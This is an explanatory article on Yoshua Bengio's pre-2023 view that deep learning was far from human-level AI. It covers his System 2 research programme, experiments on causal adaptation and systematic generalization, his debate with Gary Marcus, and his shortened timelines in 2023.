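# Yoshua Bengio's view before 2023 that deep learning was far from human-level AI

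## What did Bengio say about human-level AI before 2023?

Between 2016 and the end of 2022, Yoshua Bengio repeatedly told interviewers and audiences that deep learning was still far from human-level AI. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. The Batch, an AI newsletter, also credits him with an early attention mechanism, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others.

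Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on examples. A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each layer turns the output of the layer below into a more abstract description, so with an image the network may go from pixels to edges, then corners, then whole objects. To train the network, researchers show it an example, measure the error in its answer, and use a method called backpropagation to pass that error back through the layers and work out how each connection should change. In supervised learning, which was behind most of deep learning's commercial successes in the 2010s, people must supply the correct answer for every example.

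Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the broad range of cognitive tasks. Many researchers call much the same thing "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Bengio preferred "human-level AI" because he was sure that machines could become as intelligent as humans but much less sure that any intelligence could be completely general.

He also borrowed the terms System 1 and System 2 from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, which people use to recognise a face. System 2 is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking, which they use to plan a route through an unfamiliar city. Bengio thought that deep learning had become very good at System 1 tasks but had barely started on System 2. He did not believe that scaling would be enough to fix this. Scaling means adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) while keeping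 a model's basic design. It had improved language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, wrote noticeably better text than its predecessor GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion.

### From 2016 to 2022

By January 2016 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI might threaten humanity, and MIT Technology Review asked Bengio whether people should worry. In Knight's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) he answered that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". He named two big unsolved problems, unsupervised learning (learning without human labels) and language. He said a machine would understand language when people could give it a paragraph, ask it any question about the paragraph, and get a reasonable answer of the kind a human would give. "We are still far from that," he said. Of his statements from these years, this is the easiest to check,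 but it covers only reading, so a machine could pass the test and still fall well short of people at other things.

On 6 January 2017, Bengio gave a talk titled *Creating Human-Level AI* at a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. On a slide headed "Where We Are: Still Far Away", he noted that every industrial success so far rested on supervised learning, and that networks still relied on superficial clues, for instance reporting an animal because the background was green. On another slide he listed what was missing: more autonomous learning, discovery of underlying causes, reasoning about completely new situations, actual understanding of language, and enough computing power for models large enough to hold human-level knowledge.

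Bengio accepted that a network's size mattered. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, he agreed that the computing power of the day would probably not suffice for a network with the broad knowledge of a typical adult. But he also said that going from 100 layers to 10,000 would not solve the problem, and that learning itself needed "some fairly drastic changes". As evidence, he said that the best methods needed millions of examples to understand even very simple artificial environments, where a person might need dozens.

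Bengio's fullest statement for a general audience is in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford's book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Ford held the interviews between February and August 2018 and let each person revise the edited text, so the wording is probably what Bengio wanted to say. "We are far from human-level AI," Bengio told Ford, because the field still had very difficult problems to solve. He and many of his colleagues thought the field lacked basic ingredients, such as a way for machines to grasp cause and effect, though some people wondered whether more data or computing power would be enough.

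Bengio held the same view through 2019, although his remarks on scaling became more pointed. In June he told the media scholar Toshie Takahashi that there was "a long way towards human level AI" (*Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*). *Yoshua Bengio on Human vs Machine Intelligence* (Synced, 2019) reports that at a Montreal summit in October, he praised progress that had surpassed his expectations but said it was mostly about perception. He disagreed with people who thought the field was done and needed only larger datasets, bigger models and faster chips, saying that "there are actually many pieces in the puzzle that are missing."

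On 11 December 2019, Bengio gave a keynote titled *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. On an early slide headlined "Still far from human-level AI!", he asked whether larger datasets, larger models and faster computers were enough. He spent the rest of the talk on how to extend deep learning to System 2.

GPT-3 came out the following year and made the case for scaling look much stronger. In 2021, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton discussed scaling in their published Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*. They granted that scaling up a system often improved it dramatically, and they expected further scaling to improve existing systems a lot. But they held that current deep learning had fundamental deficiencies that scaling alone could not overcome. They wrote that supervised learning needed too many labels, that learning by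 trial and error needed far too many trials, and that current systems coped worse than humans when conditions changed. They also described deep learning for System 2 tasks as "still in its infancy".

This is the most authoritative version of the claim, since all three prizewinners signed it, but they gave less support for it than their signatures suggest. They compared machines with human learners and found that the machines did worse, which shows that there was a gap in 2021. To show that scaling could not close the gap, they would have needed evidence such as gains levelling off as models grew. They offered none, and their examples (GPT-3, and two chatbots that kept improving as they got bigger) suggested the opposite.

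Bengio last stated his old view at the very end of 2022, in a short essay for The Batch. He wrote that the differences between humans and state-of-the-art systems led him to believe that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap". He thought models needed a human-like ability to discover high-level concepts and reason with them. He put some hope in generative flow networks, a method from his own group that builds an explanation or a plan one piece at a time.

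Bengio published his doubts about scaling a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. His essay ran in Andrew Ng's New Year newsletter, *Hopes for 2023 from Yoshua Bengio, Been Kim, Douwe Kiela, Reza Zadeh*. Ng's opening letter includes the words "As 2023 approaches", which puts the issue in late December, and Kiela was already writing about how ChatGPT had caught the public imagination. Bengio did not mention ChatGPT by name, but he wrote that designers trained text generators merely to predict the next word, and that such systems were often highly confident when they were wrong.

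### Whether, when and how

When Bengio called deep learning far from human-level AI, he was judging the deep learning of the time, not expressing pessimism about AI as a whole. He gave quite different answers depending on whether people asked him if human-level AI was possible, when it would arrive, or what it would develop from.

Bengio had no doubt that human-level AI was possible. Takahashi told him that John Daugman, a Cambridge professor, considered AGI an illusion from science fiction because scientists did not understand even a single neuron. Bengio disagreed, saying that the human brain is a very complex machine and that he saw no reason to believe researchers would never work out its principles.

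Bengio declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive. When Ford asked for his best guess, he said, "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," though he did say it would not happen in the next few years. Eighteen of Ford's interviewees named a year by which they thought human-level AI was at least as likely as not. Their answers ranged from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099. Five others declined to guess. Ford does not name them, but Bengio's printed answer suggests that he was one. Bengio told Takahashi, "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years." When Takahashi mentioned a DeepMind researcher who expected AGI in 20 or 30 years, Bengio asked, "How does he know?"

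He explained the refusal with an image that he credited to LeCun. Researchers climbing a hill see only the next few steps, and the summit looks like the end of the journey. Near the top they begin to see other hills that the first one had hidden, and there may be more behind those. In deep learning, the first hill was discovering how to train networks with many layers. Researchers saw the limits of the resulting systems only after they had mostly solved that problem. They can't tell how many hills remain, so they can't say how long the climb will take.

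The image implies that human-level AI could be near or far off, and Bengio recognized this. He told Takahashi that the obstacles researchers were then working on might be the last ones before human-level AI, or that there might be ten more big challenges that nobody had yet perceived, so he was not predicting a long wait. In 2023 he summed up his old estimate as "decades to centuries", which leaves out the short end of the range he gave in 2019. He did claim to know that particular abilities were missing, and that larger versions of existing systems would not supply them.

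He was again confident that human-level AI would grow out of neural networks. He told Ford that most of the concepts behind deep learning were here to stay, although "they're not enough to get us to AGI". He pointed out that the brain is all neural networks, so the task was to find new architectures and training methods that would let neural networks reason, explain and plan. He thought common sense would come from learning, so nobody would have to put it in bit by bit. On the podcast he put the most emphasis on how networks learn. The networks of the day mostly absorbed data that people had collected, and he wanted them to act on the world and see what happened, as infants do.

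### What he concluded about risk

Bengio's technical view led him to play down the idea that AI might escape human control. When Knight asked him in 2016 about AI that improves itself and becomes hard to control, Bengio replied that this was not how researchers built AI. A learning machine does improve itself, he said, but very slowly, from millions of examples, and in very specialised ways. He joked that he used to think the field should call itself "artificial stupidity".

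Two years later Ford raised the same warnings from Musk and Hawking, and Bengio said he was "not concerned about these things". He said such scenarios did not fit how people built AI at the time. He had no idea whether things might be different in a few decades, "but that is science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He added that the fears were perhaps distracting from problems that governments and companies could act on immediately. He similarly told Fridman that existential risk was very unlikely but worth academic study, just as scientists might study what would happen if a meteorite struck the Earth.

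He was concerned about AI more generally. He campaigned against autonomous weapons and had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on them. He thought it wrong to let machines decide whether a prisoner should go free, because they had no moral understanding. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, he called AI-driven advertising a danger to democracy. He also worried about the use of face recognition by authoritarian governments, about discrimination that systems learn from biased data, and about job losses, which he thought might arrive over one decade or three. Looking further ahead, he told the audience at Asilomar that AIs that act in the world would need to incorporate human values, and asked, "How will we train wise AI?"

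Bengio's argument from current methods was reasonable about the systems of 2018, which could not plan an escape from anything. But he was using it to say what society should attend to, and that depends heavily on when human-level AI will arrive. If nobody knows when that will be, and ten years is possible, the weakness of present systems is not enough to make it "not a pressing question". One would also have to believe that there will be time to prepare once they get stronger. Bengio acknowledged that he could not say what AI would be like in 50 years, but in these interviews he did not consider what it would mean for human-level AI to come in five.

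### The debate with Gary Marcus

On 23 December 2019, twelve days after the NeurIPS keynote, Bengio debated Gary Marcus at Mila. Marcus was a professor emeritus of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of deep learning. According to Montreal.AI's *DEBATE: Yoshua Bengio | Gary Marcus*, the two-hour event was titled "The Best Way Forward for AI".

The debate grew out of a quarrel between symbolists and connectionists that was already half a century old. According to The Batch's *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, symbolists hold that rule-based algorithms are crucial to cognition, while connectionists expect machine intelligence to come from wiring enough neurons together and training them well. Marcus had spent the previous year needling the connectionists on Twitter. But a year before the debate, in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he had argued that AI would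 need both deep learning and symbol manipulation, the kind of explicit operations on symbols that ordinary computer programs perform.

Bengio and Marcus held similar views on the shortcomings of existing systems. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus illustrated deep learning's key weakness by quoting Bengio, who had written with colleagues in 2019 that current methods seemed weak at generalising beyond the training distribution (the range of cases that the training examples cover).

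They differed on the remedy. Bengio wanted neural networks to learn many of the abilities that symbolic AI had aimed at. At NeurIPS he had said he wanted systems that could recombine known concepts in new ways, keep knowledge in small exchangeable pieces, and manipulate variables. He had told Fridman that people can't consciously inspect much of what they know, including most common sense, so nobody can write it down as rules. He also said that symbolic systems handled uncertainty badly and lacked distributed representations, which he saw as the great strength of neural networks. In a distributed representation, a pattern of numbers stands for each concept and similar concepts get similar patterns, so a network that has learned something about Tuesday can apply much of it to Thursday. He thought symbolic systems had one real advantage. Their knowledge came in separate rules, so changing one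 need not break the others, whereas a neural network was a "big blob of parameters" in which new learning could destroy old.

It is hard to say how much Bengio and Marcus disagreed. In 2016 Bengio had spoken of a need to "marry" reasoning and logic with deep learning, which sounds like Marcus's view, but in 2018 he told Ford that he did not have a hybrid system in mind. Smith, in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020), reported that the two found common ground on building hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the history of the various methods. Within four days of the debate, Bengio had published a reply to Marcus and a definition of deep learning, and on New Year's Day Marcus answered with an essay partly about terminology.

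Bengio's forecast depended on what he meant by "deep learning." Marcus recalled in MIT Technology Review in March 2020 that Bengio had described deep learning's only commitment as being neurologically based. If the term is that broad, the prediction that human-level AI will come from an extended form of deep learning excludes very little besides hand-written rules. The claim that scaling existing deep learning would not produce human-level AI could be proved wrong much more easily.

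## What did he think deep learning lacked, and what was the evidence?

In his NeurIPS keynote of December 2019, Bengio complained that deep learning systems needed too many examples, relied on human labels and made stupid errors. Most of his argument then concerned an assumption in machine learning theory that he thought failed for any system that acts in the world, and what could replace it.

### When the world changes

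The assumption is that data are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that every training and test example is drawn separately from the same fixed range of cases, with the same probabilities. If that holds, a network that does well on examples its designers held back from training will also do well in use. Researchers often shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, which makes the two sets alike even if the world changed while they were collecting the data. Bengio questioned this habit in the keynote.

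An agent, meaning a system that acts, can't rely on its data being independent and identically distributed (iid). Its own actions and those of other agents change its surroundings, and it may have to work in a new place or towards a new goal. It therefore needs out-of-distribution generalization, which means performing well on cases that differ systematically from the training examples. In a later talk, Bengio blamed the lack of this ability for the unreliability of commercial machine learning, including systems that process language.

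A learner that drops the iid assumption needs another assumption in its place to generalize from old cases to new ones. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. In *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, Bengio (2020) concluded that no intelligence is completely general and that every learner needs inductive biases, which are assumptions that favour some solutions over others. He added that strong inductive biases can reduce the number of examples or trials a learner needs to master a task by up to an exponential factor.

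He proposed that when conditions change, it is usually because an intervention has directly changed only a few causes or mechanisms. His reason was that a physical action happens at one place and one time. Switching off a lamp, for example, changes nearly every pixel in a camera's image but only one fact about the room. A learner that describes the room in terms of lamps and switches therefore has little to revise and needs few new observations. Bengio thus expected the high-level concepts of System 2 to help with unfamiliar situations as well as with reasoning.

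### Cause and effect with two variables

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) worked out the simplest case in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. In one of their examples, rain makes people open umbrellas, but opening umbrellas does not make it rain. A model can still store the relationship in either order. It can hold the probability of rain and the probability of open umbrellas given the weather, or the probability of open umbrellas and the probability of rain given whether umbrellas are open.

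Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and a person has an umbrella open 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The person then moves to a city where it rains 60% of the time and keeps the same habits.

| Order | Stored probability | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first | Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Cause first | Umbrella, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
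| Cause first | Umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effect first | Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Effect first | Rain, given umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Effect first | Rain, given no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Both orders describe both cities correctly. But the cause-first model has to change one number, and the effect-first model has to change all three.

The gap widens as the variables take more values. Suppose A causes B and each has 10 possible values. P(A) then has 9 free parameters, since the ten probabilities must add up to 1. P(B|A), the probability of B given A, has 90, because it needs 9 for each value of A. If only P(A) changes, a model that stores P(A)P(B|A) must update 9 parameters. A model that stores P(B)P(A|B) may have to update all 99, because P(B) and P(A|B) both depend on P(A). For N values, the numbers are N − 1 and N² − 1.

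This difference can reveal which variable is the cause. The two models fit data from one unchanging distribution equally well, so more of that data would not help identify the cause. Bengio and Deleu's team trained both models on plenty of data, changed P(A) at random, and let both adapt to new examples in small steps. Over 10,000 runs with 10 possible values per variable, the cause-first model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and the other model eventually caught up.

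The team then made speed of adaptation into something a learner could optimize. Let L(A→B) be the probability that the A-causes-B model gives to the new examples as they arrive, with an update after each one, and let L(B→A) be the same for its rival. The learner also holds a belief p, between 0 and 1, that A causes B. It adjusts p to reduce

R = −log [ p · L(A→B) + (1 − p) · L(B→A) ]

R is low when p gives more weight to the model that predicted better while it was still adapting. Each adjustment moves p towards the probability that A causes B, given the new examples. The learner started at p = 0.5 and became practically certain of the right answer within 500 rounds of change, without being told what was changing.

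The cause-first model's advantage fades once both models have seen enough new data. It is also much smaller if P(B|A) changes and P(A) does not, since the cause-first model must then update 90 of its 99 parameters. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that counting parameters does not properly explain the advantage. The known limits on how fast this kind of training works usually depend on how far the parameters must move rather than how many must change.

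After a change to the cause, the cause-first model has a smaller squared distance to move than the effect-first model, by a factor of at least the number of values each variable can take. But after an intervention on the effect, such as fixing how often people open umbrellas whatever the weather, the effect-first model can have less far to move. In simulations with 20 values, using the original team's way of generating distributions, it adapted faster. Over an even mix of the two interventions, the cause-first model still adapted faster. When Le Priol and colleagues generated the distributions differently, the cause-first model adapted only slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after changes to the effect. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) likewise reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster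 than other structured ones.

So fast adaptation is a tendency that depends on where the change falls, as Bengio himself helped to show. The larger gap in the argument is that the learner was given A and B and didn't have to discover them. A robot with a camera gets pixels and has to discover that rain and umbrellas exist. In 2019 the team tried only the easiest version of that problem, in which the learner had to find a single angle to separate two mixed signals. The learner succeeded, and the team called their work "only a first step".

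### A few concepts at a time

In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Bengio had already suggested that a network might find such variables using an inductive bias modelled on human awareness. He used "consciousness" to mean only what a person is aware of at a given moment and can report and reason about, and set aside the question of what experience feels like.

In the proposed design, one network reads the input and maintains a large "unconscious" state with everything it currently represents. An attention mechanism picks a few elements from it to form a smaller "conscious" state, which corresponds to a thought. A third network, the verifier, later checks the thought against what happened. Training would push the unconscious state towards variables that allow short, useful statements. For example, when a pile of blocks collapses near the edge of a table, it may be easy to predict whether the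 blocks will fall off, even though nobody can predict every pixel of the collapse. The statement that they will fall off involves only a few concepts.

By the time of the keynote, Bengio had expressed this as a claim about probability. He proposed that the joint distribution of high-level variables forms a sparse factor graph, meaning that it can be written as a product of many factors that each involve only a few variables. For example, "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" is a strong prediction from very little information. Goyal and Bengio argued in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) that knowledge people can conveniently put into words has this property. They speculated that evolution may have enforced it by keeping human working memory small.

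The 2017 paper contains no experiments, and Bengio left open a central part of the design, the training objective for the attention mechanism. If the mechanism were rewarded only for correct predictions, it would learn to pick things that are trivial to predict. He did not know what other objective to use, beyond the agent's overall reward. The consciousness prior was therefore a plan for research, not evidence that existing networks lacked anything.

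Kahneman himself had doubts about using his two systems in this way. He spoke at *AI Debate 2* (2020), a Montreal.AI event that Gary Marcus moderated. According to an attendee's blog post, *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), he pointed out that human System 1 contains much more than the AI equivalent did, such as a model of the world. If Kahneman was right, deep learning lacked part of System 1 too, and adding deliberate reasoning would not be enough. Bengio had conceded some of this in the keynote a year earlier, when he listed better world models among the missing ingredients and ended with the hypothesis that System 2 needs good System 1 abilities to work efficiently.

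One part of the programme did produce a working system. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) redesigned the recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. In an ordinary recurrent network, every part of the memory can affect every other part at each step. The team, which Bengio co-supervised, divided the memory into about six modules with separate parameters. At each step, an attention mechanism scores how relevant the input is to each module. Only the top few modules read the input and update themselves, and they may then draw information from the others, which stay unchanged. The researchers compared this to two balls that move independently until they collide.

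They tested the design on a copying task. A network read a short string of characters followed by 50 blank steps, then had to reproduce the string. All the systems learned this. When the researchers lengthened the gap to 200 steps, the modular network still copied perfectly, with an error score of 0.00. Two versions of the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, scored 3.56 and 4.32. A transformer, the attention-based design later used for GPT-3, scored 0.54.

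The task suited the design, since a module that stays inactive during the blanks loses no information. In a harder test, the networks were trained to recognize handwritten digits at low resolution and then tested on larger images. The best modular network's accuracy fell from 90% on 16 × 16 images to 38% on 24 × 24 images. That was still better than the transformer's 23%, but a modular network with one more active module scored only 22%. Modularity helped with some changes, but these networks were still far from handling change in general.

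### New combinations of familiar parts

Bengio's most specific criticism of existing networks concerned systematic generalization, the ability to understand combinations of known concepts that never appeared in training. For example, a person trapped in a car may think of breaking the window with a headrest without ever having seen anyone do it. Bengio told the NeurIPS audience that deep learning was "not very successful" at this, and he cited two studies.

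*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. The networks had to turn each command into a sequence of actions, such as a left turn and then a jump for "jump left". SCAN has only 13 words and 6 actions, and each command has exactly one correct answer. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and held back different commands for testing.

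| Commands held back for testing | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks did very well on the random split, which satisfies the iid assumption. In the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" on its own many times, and "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but the networks still failed on "jump twice". Oddly, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

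Lake and Baroni traced the "jump" failure to how the network represented the word. It gave similar internal patterns to "run", "look" and "walk", but because "jump" never appeared in a combination during training, its pattern resembled none of them. They acknowledged that the test might be unfair, since little in the training data indicated that jumping was the same sort of thing as walking. When they added 8 different combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

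Other researchers disputed how much SCAN measured. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN did not always capture the intended kind of generalization, and that models that did well on it could do badly at turning actions back into commands. Loula and colleagues answered the complaint about an isolated word in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). They tested new arrangements of words that the networks had already been trained on in combination, and the networks still did not learn the rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a study in which convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, did better on SCAN than recurrent networks but still made unsystematic errors.

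Lake and Baroni also did not give the "jump" test to people, though they suspected people would find it easy. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) cautions that human reasoning is often not perfectly systematic either.

SCAN showed that a network can score almost perfectly on an ordinary test without learning simple rules, but it could not show that larger networks would fail in the same way. The biggest networks in the study had two layers of 400 units in each half, or several million parameters by a rough count, a tiny fraction of what GPT-3 had. The best design for long sequences had a single layer of 50 units, so extra size did not help within this narrow range. The networks were also trained only on SCAN, whereas ordinary English text would have contained plenty of evidence that jumping resembles walking.

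Bengio also cited *Systematic Generalization* (2018), in which Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues asked networks yes-or-no questions about pictures of scattered letters and digits, such as whether an A was to the left of a B. In the hardest version, each symbol on the left of a training question was paired with only one symbol on the right, and the test used all the other pairs. Two general-purpose networks, FiLM and MAC, got 34.7% and 13.7% of the answers wrong, where guessing would get about 50% wrong. A network made of small modules connected in a tree solved the task, but the researchers had chosen the tree themselves. When networks had to learn the arrangement, they often learned a poor one.

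In 3 of its 15 training runs, however, MAC got only about 0.5% wrong. So an ordinary network could represent the systematic solution, and sometimes learned it in training. This is stronger evidence for Bengio's claim that deep learning needed better inductive biases than for any claim that neural networks cannot generalize systematically.

In the same month as the keynote, *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019), which Bengio co-authored, extended the work to more natural questions. It started from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated questions about simple 3D scenes. Many models scored 97–99% on these questions. CLEVR includes phrases such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but none of those comparisons contains such a phrase. The team wrote seven tests from missing combinations like this one. FiLM scored between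 34% and 66% on six of them, and MAC lost 15% to 35% of its usual accuracy on the same six.

Adding symbols did not solve the problem. The team also tested a hybrid system, in which a neural network translated each question into a small program and conventional software ran it. The hybrid scored at least 95% on four tests but averaged only 33%, 50% and 70% on the three that involved "and" or "or". The errors came from the neural translator, since the software ran whatever program it received. When the team added 36 examples of each kind, with the correct programs, the hybrid answered practically everything correctly. MAC improved a great deal from the same number of questions but still fell short of its normal accuracy on six tests. As with "jump", the networks could learn the new combinations, but only from examples that a person presumably would not need.

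### How many examples a learner needs

Bengio thought that this need for so many examples was a weakness of deep learning as a whole. "We have machines that learn in a very narrow way," he said in the keynote, according to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019). The article's own example is OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years before it beat the world champions.

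His group had measured the problem in a simple simulated world. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built *BabyAI*, a grid of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes in which an agent follows instructions such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". They wanted people to teach such an agent eventually, but existing methods needed so many demonstrations that they used a programmed bot as the teacher. To succeed 99% of the time at going to a red ball in a single room, the agent needed about 50,000 to 62,000 demonstrations. To go to any named object in a maze of nine rooms, it needed 341,000 to 409,000. Learning by trial and error took about 2 to 10 times as many attempts. On the hardest of the 19 levels, which combined every skill, the agent succeeded 77% of the time after a million demonstrations.

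The researchers concluded that teaching by real people would require at least a thousandfold improvement. This was good evidence about agents that start from nothing, but it is less useful as a comparison with human learning, because the agent had to discover what "red" and "ball" meant and how to move, while even a small child brings years of experience to such a game. Prior training helped in some cases. Practice at going to named objects in one room roughly halved the number of demonstrations the agent needed for the maze. But practice at crossing a maze without needing to understand instructions increased the number, so the agent could not reliably use what it had learned.

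The figures also depended heavily on details of the agent. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, again including Bengio, 2020) made three minor changes to the network and to how it received its view of the grid. Success on the hardest level rose from 77% to 90.4%. In the single-room task, where the agent has to walk up to a red ball, the new agent passed 99% success with 5,000 demonstrations. That was about a tenth of the earlier estimate, but still a lot for such a simple task.

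## Why did he shorten his estimate in 2023?

Bengio changed his mind over the winter and spring after ChatGPT's release, as he described in an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He immediately looked for ChatGPT's failures, found odd cases in which its answers were incoherent, and took them as a sign that it was still a long way from System 2 abilities. But within a month or two, he grew more impressed. He decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people exchanging text with it can't tell it from a human. He had not expected this. ChatGPT still made up facts and contradicted itself, but in most cases it could produce "the appearance of reasoning".

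OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023, and Bengio saw clear progress on System 2 tasks. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. This was an informed guess, because OpenAI had not published the design. If he was right, scaling had produced some of the progress he had expected to require new methods.

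### A separate model of the world

That same month, Bengio was still arguing that scaling would not be enough. In a blog post, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, he and his PhD student Edward Hu granted that scaling seemed to work really well, but thought that more of it was unlikely to fix large models' factual errors and unpredictable behaviour. They pointed to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that had turned up many tasks on which larger models did worse. The organisers had asked for such tasks, so the results did not show how common they were.

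Bengio and Hu attributed the unreliability to language models using one network for two jobs. The network has to represent how the world works, which is the job of a world model, and use that representation to answer questions, which they called inference. In the board game Go, the world model is tiny because it consists of a few rules, but playing like a champion takes a very large network because there are far too many possible continuations to examine one by one. They therefore wanted a large inference machine and a compact world model, which would be less likely to encode chance patterns in limited data as general truths.

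They proposed to separate the world model from the inference machine and train them together. The inference machine would train on questions that the system generated, and the world model would score each answer for consistency with what it had learned. Only computing power limits the number of such questions, so the inference machine could grow very large without running out of examples.

Bengio gave a simpler example from mathematics that spring on the podcast Eye on AI. The world model would check that each step of a proof was logical and used known facts. The inference machine would propose the steps and get a very bad reward if it made something up. ChatGPT had no such check. When Bengio tested it on addition and multiplication, it did well with one-digit numbers but usually got three-digit numbers wrong, even if he told it to work step by step.

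To train the inference machine, his group had developed generative flow networks. These build an answer through a sequence of random choices, for example by adding one atom at a time to a molecule. A reward R measures how good the finished answer x is, and training aims to make the probability of producing x proportional to its reward:

P(x) = R(x) / (the sum of R over all possible answers)

Suppose three theories could explain some data, with rewards of 4, 4 and 2. A perfectly trained generative flow network would propose them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get the highest reward, would settle on one of the top two. Bengio wanted a system to keep considering all the plausible theories, because one that can detect where they disagree can act cautiously there, whereas ChatGPT often gave wrong answers confidently.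 Real problems have too many possible answers to add up all their rewards, so the network has to learn to approximate the right probabilities.

Researchers had already used the method to search for drug molecules and to propose diagrams of which variables cause which others. These results were useful but far narrower than the general reasoning Bengio hoped for.

### From the pause letter to a number

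Also in March, Bengio signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gary Marcus, his opponent in the 2019 debate, signed it too. Bengio told Eye on AI that he might not have signed a year earlier, before people could talk to a machine without being sure that it was one. He thought others could exploit this uncertainty in ways that endangered democracy. He had not written the letter, and he doubted that the companies would comply.

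Over the next few months he put numbers on his new view. He gave a range in June in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a broader one in July in the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) for a US Senate hearing, and the best-known version in August. TIME reported the same figures in a September profile. The forecasts sound similar but are about different things.

| 2023 source | What the forecast was about | Range | Confidence |
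|---|---|---|---|
| June FAQ | Superhuman AI, which outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks" | 5 to 20 years | 95% |
| July testimony | Human-level AI, at least comparable to people on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades | None given |
| August post | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | 90% |
| TIME profile | AI that outperforms people at all tasks | 5 to 20 years | None given |

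The June and August figures can both be right. Human-level AI can't arrive later than superhuman AI, so it is at least as likely to arrive within five years, which could leave less probability for the period between 5 and 20 years. But Bengio was probably using round numbers. He expected the two milestones to come close together because computers have advantages over brains. For example, he noted that computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits of information per second.

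He was also less sure than these percentages imply. On 22 June, two days before he published the FAQ, he took part in the Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. In an interview before the debate, he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, "I don't really know when it's going to happen." He said society should start work "whether it's three years or 30 years", and both numbers fall outside his 95% range.

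### Scale and his own research

Bengio shortened his estimate mainly because he was surprised by how much scale alone had achieved and believed his own research might close the remaining gap. In the FAQ he wrote that the speed of recent progress suggested the rest might take only a few years and "minor algorithmic changes". In August he added that he had spent over two years on a way of training large networks that could potentially bridge the System 2 gap. He also noted that companies were now putting billions of dollars into the search.

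Bengio's hopes for his own research depend on his old diagnosis that deep learning is missing something. He told the senators that AI still lacked aspects of reasoning, but that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough". In the FAQ, he had an imagined sceptic repeat his old warning that the top of one mountain may reveal another behind it. "Very true," he replied, but his concern did not depend on scaling being sufficient. He added that there might or might not be another major obstacle, and that researchers were already working on all the known ones. He had allowed in 2019 that no further obstacle might remain, but by 2023 he took that possibility much more seriously.

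Bengio probably changed his mind because of the chatbots, which made human-level AI look much closer. He had pursued his own method for a long time before ChatGPT without announcing that human-level AI was near. The success of scaling was also better evidence than the promise of his method, because anyone could try the chatbots, whereas the method's promise was his own judgement of his unfinished work.

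### How he remembered his old estimate

In 2023, Bengio gave three accounts of his earlier view. In June he said he had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years. In July he told the Senate he had expected human-level AI in a few decades to a century, and in August he wrote that his estimate had been "decades to centuries".

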